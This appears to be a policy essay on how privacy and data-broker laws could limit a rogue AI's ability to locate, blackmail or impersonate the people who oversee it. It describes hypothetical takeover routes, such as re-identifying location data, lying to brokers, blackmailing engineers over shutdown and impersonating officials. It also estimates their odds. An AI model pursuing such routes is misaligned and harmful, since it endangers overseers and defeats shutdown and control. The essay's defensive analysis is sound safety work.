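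The ruling keeps a deterrent in place for some of the most revealing location data. That deterrent may weaken in practice, because the Congressional Research Service thinks more companies might now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. The ruling also doesn't affect brokers that get locations from apps.

### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen the GDPR by narrowing what counts as personal data. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would be personal only if the organisation holding it could identify the person.

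This could create a loophole that an AI is well placed to exploit. A company with a file of phone movements without names might argue that the GDPR did not apply because it could not identify anyone. An AI that bought the file could then identify the people in it, as the agent did in the Swiss test by Thees and colleagues.

EU governments have resisted the change. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* describes a February 2026 draft that removed the new definition. A May draft dropped three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In June the proposal was still before the Council, where member states negotiate.

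### Would a seller notice that the buyer was an AI?

None of these laws requires a broker to find out whether its customer is a person. Each makes the seller check something else:

| Measure | What the seller has to check | What an AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on selling location | Whether the data are precise and about a resident | Use rough locations, or follow people in other states |
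| California's Delete Act | Whether the person has asked for deletion | Look up people who have not asked, or use public records |
| Foreign-adversary limits | Whether the buyer has ties to a listed country | Pose as an American company |
| Maryland's limits on sales to police | Whether the agency has a warrant or similar order | Use data the agency already holds |
| GDPR | Whether the sale has a lawful purpose and basis | Invent a purpose, or find a seller who doesn't ask |

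The first two would hinder an AI more reliably because they don't depend on the buyer telling the truth, but they protect only some of the people an AI might look for.

Requiring data brokers to verify their buyers would address the problem directly. US law already requires credit bureaus to check who is asking for a credit report and why, but brokers have no such duty for most other data. Lawmakers could extend it to location files and home addresses. AISI's test suggests that these checks would have been a real obstacle for an AI in 2025. If sellers kept records of their buyers, those records could also help investigators trace an AI afterwards.

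Identity checks would fail if they accepted a claim without verifying it, as happened when the carriers' buyers posed as police officers. An AI could also use a real customer's account or recruit someone to buy the data in their own name. And a single careless broker could make the other brokers' checks ineffective, because copies of the data are identical and easy to resell.

### Data that are already out

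Laws on future sales do little about files that an AI might already find. How much those files would tell it depends on how quickly they go out of date. Suppose a fixed share of people move each year, everyone is equally likely to move, and nobody updates the file. If *m* is that share, the fraction of addresses still right after *t* years is (1 − *m*)ᵗ. Estimates of how many Americans move each year range from roughly 8 to 12 per cent, depending on the survey:

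| Age of the file | Still right if 8% move each year | Still right if 12% move each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% | 88% |
| 3 years | 78% | 68% |
| 5 years | 66% | 53% |
| 10 years | 43% | 28% |

The real figures are probably somewhat higher, because the same people tend to move repeatedly. If half the population moved at a rate of 2 per cent a year and the other half at 14 per cent, the average would still be 8 per cent, but 69 per cent of addresses would be correct after five years instead of 66. An established executive with a house and children at school is likely to be in the half that moves less.

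The table assumes that every address was right at the start. A broker file in which only 60 per cent were right would be about 40 per cent right after five years at the lower moving rate. The table also assumes that the AI cannot update the file. If property registers and people-search sites stay open, the AI could get current addresses from them, and banning some other source would hardly make its data less accurate.

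Stopping collection tomorrow would leave existing personal data in circulation, including details that don't go out of date, such as birth dates and fingerprints. Old secrets also stay true, though they may lose their value as leverage if the person divorces, retires or tells someone.

The benefit of collecting less data depends on when a dangerous AI appears. If it appeared within three years, most of today's addresses would still be correct, and most of the people who mattered to its plans would already have long records. If it appeared in twenty years, many of those people would be children now, and today's laws could determine how much anyone knows about them. Current location is an exception because an effective ban would deprive an AI of new data on people's movements almost immediately, though it could still learn their habits from older files.

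### Protecting the people an AI would most want to reach

General rules on collecting and selling data mostly protect people whom an AI would have little reason to look for. Narrower rules would protect people whose help or obedience could change the outcome of a takeover attempt, such as officials who regulate AI, engineers who can shut a system down and staff at data centres.

Lawmakers could give people who oversee powerful AI systems the kind of privacy protection that judges already have. After Judge Esther Salas's son was murdered in an attack on her home, New Jersey passed a law that lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand the removal of their home addresses and sue companies that refuse. Congress passed a law for federal judges in 2022, which also bars brokers from selling their personal details. Protection for AI overseers would have to cover their families, because an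 address listed under a spouse's name is just as useful to an attacker, and perhaps their assistants and drivers, since Israel found Iran's leaders through their bodyguards' phones.

A special list of protected people could help an AI. A broker has to know whose address to remove, so an AI that broke into the broker could learn who had asked. A list of 500 engineers who can shut down AI systems would save it a lot of searching. But an engineer who used DROP would be one of more than 550,000 people, so her request would reveal very little. This is a reason to have both kinds of protection, since a large general system makes it harder to pick out the few people who need protection most.

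General rules also protect people who nobody yet knows will need protection. A junior official today may be the minister responsible for AI in ten years, and removing her address then would not erase what brokers had already sold.

Organisations could also practise data minimization internally by giving their own AI systems less data, which would restrict the access route with the fewest obstacles. Suppose an insurer has 2 million customers and an AI agent handles 40 claims a day. If the agent can open every file, it can look up anyone. If it can open only the files for its current claims, it will see about 10,000 in a working year, or about 0.5 per cent of customers. The protection is weaker if the insurer runs 100 copies of the agent that can share what they read, because together they might see up to half the files.

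Such limits need no new law, and they work even if the model's aims are bad, as long as it can't get around the access controls. They do make some work less convenient for the insurer. For example, an agent that investigates fraud may have good reason to compare thousands of customers. The insurer might instead show it patterns with the names removed, but that would protect people less than it seems, because models are good at working out whose records they are seeing.

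Some of the best protections would work even if personal data have already leaked. Decision-makers could discuss a shutdown in person or through channels that no AI system can read, and confirm urgent requests by calling a known number. An AI with every data broker's file on them would still not know what they had decided, and would have a harder time impersonating them.

Employers could also make secrets less useful for blackmail by promising that staff who report a threat will not lose their jobs over the secret. In the earlier example, where half of those who refused reported the threat, an AI had an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden after five attempts. If nine in ten of those who refused reported it, the chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Requiring two people to approve any change to a shutdown would also help. If each had a 20 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the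 other, there would be a 4 per cent chance that both gave in.

### Costs and other benefits

Banks use broker data to check whether a new customer's name and address belong together. If brokers had to delete those records, a bank might find it harder to tell a real applicant from one an AI had invented. Some exemptions reduce this problem, because federal laws on credit and banking override parts of California's rules. Leaked files have already made these checks less reliable.

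Researchers and investigators would also lose a useful source of data. Stanford HAI lists public health research among the beneficial uses of broker data. Laura Moy, a Georgetown law professor who works with groups that want tighter privacy rules, told Maryland legislators that she had used brokers' services to find people when she was an analyst for the Manhattan district attorney. Broadband Breakfast's *States Ramp Up Restrictions on Sale of Sensitive Consumer Data* (2026) reports that legal experts at an April 2026 panel wanted lawmakers to balance privacy against services that need location data. No estimate exists of how large these losses would be, or of how much they would slow an investigation of a rogue AI.

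That last drawback is probably small if lawmakers write the rules carefully. People hunting a rogue AI mostly need server logs and payment records, not the public's phone locations (see the comparison of data and collaborators). Data minimization could still do harm if a company used it as a reason to delete the logs of what its models had done.

Collecting and selling less data would also make life harder for stalkers, fraudsters and foreign spies. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a report that a week of data on visits to and from an abortion clinic sold for $160. US Central Command has told Congress that adversaries used commercial location data against its personnel in a war. If these reasons are enough to justify banning the sale of location data, the decision depends little on how much a ban would reduce the risk from AI.

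The effect on takeover risk matters more for measures that are hard to justify on other grounds. A ban on all collection of personal data, for example, would disrupt banks and hospitals. A small and uncertain reduction in the risk of takeover would be a weak argument for such a ban while there are less disruptive ways to achieve the same reduction.

### Compared with work on AI itself

Nobody has estimated how much any privacy law would change the chance of takeover. The same is true of most AI safety work, but researchers have measured some of that work's effects on models, such as the drop in misconduct after Anthropic trained models on ethical reasoning. Nobody has tested whether models do less harm after data brokers delete their files on people.

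In the two-factor model, an AI's chance of success is *T* × *A*, where *T* is the chance that it picks the right target and *A* is the chance that it can act. Cutting either factor by a third has the same effect, so the comparison depends on how far each can be cut. Privacy law mainly lowers *T*, and it can't lower *T* very far for prominent people because leaked files, public records and their own writing remain. An organisation has much more control over *A* because it decides what its systems may do.

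With the invented numbers for an AI that people already trust with authority, its chance was 81 per cent with good data. A privacy law that undid the whole benefit of those data would reduce the chance to 45 per cent. A more realistic law that lowered *T* only from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce it to 72 per cent. Taking away most of the AI's authority, so that *A* fell from 0.9 to 0.1, would reduce it to 9 per cent, but would also make the AI far less useful, so companies are unlikely to go so far without evidence of danger.

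Security and alignment work also cover routes to takeover that may not require personal data, such as stealing money, exploiting a flaw in a server or gaining authority by doing a job well. Better monitoring could catch an AI that tries these routes, and better training might keep it from trying.

Privacy work and AI safety work seldom compete for the same people. A state attorney general who enforces a ban on selling location data, for example, would not otherwise be doing alignment research. An AI company with a fixed security budget does face a tradeoff, and it would probably gain more by limiting what its own agents can read and do than by paying to remove its staff's details from people-search sites. But removal is cheap enough that the company could reasonably also pay for it for the few employees who can stop a dangerous system.
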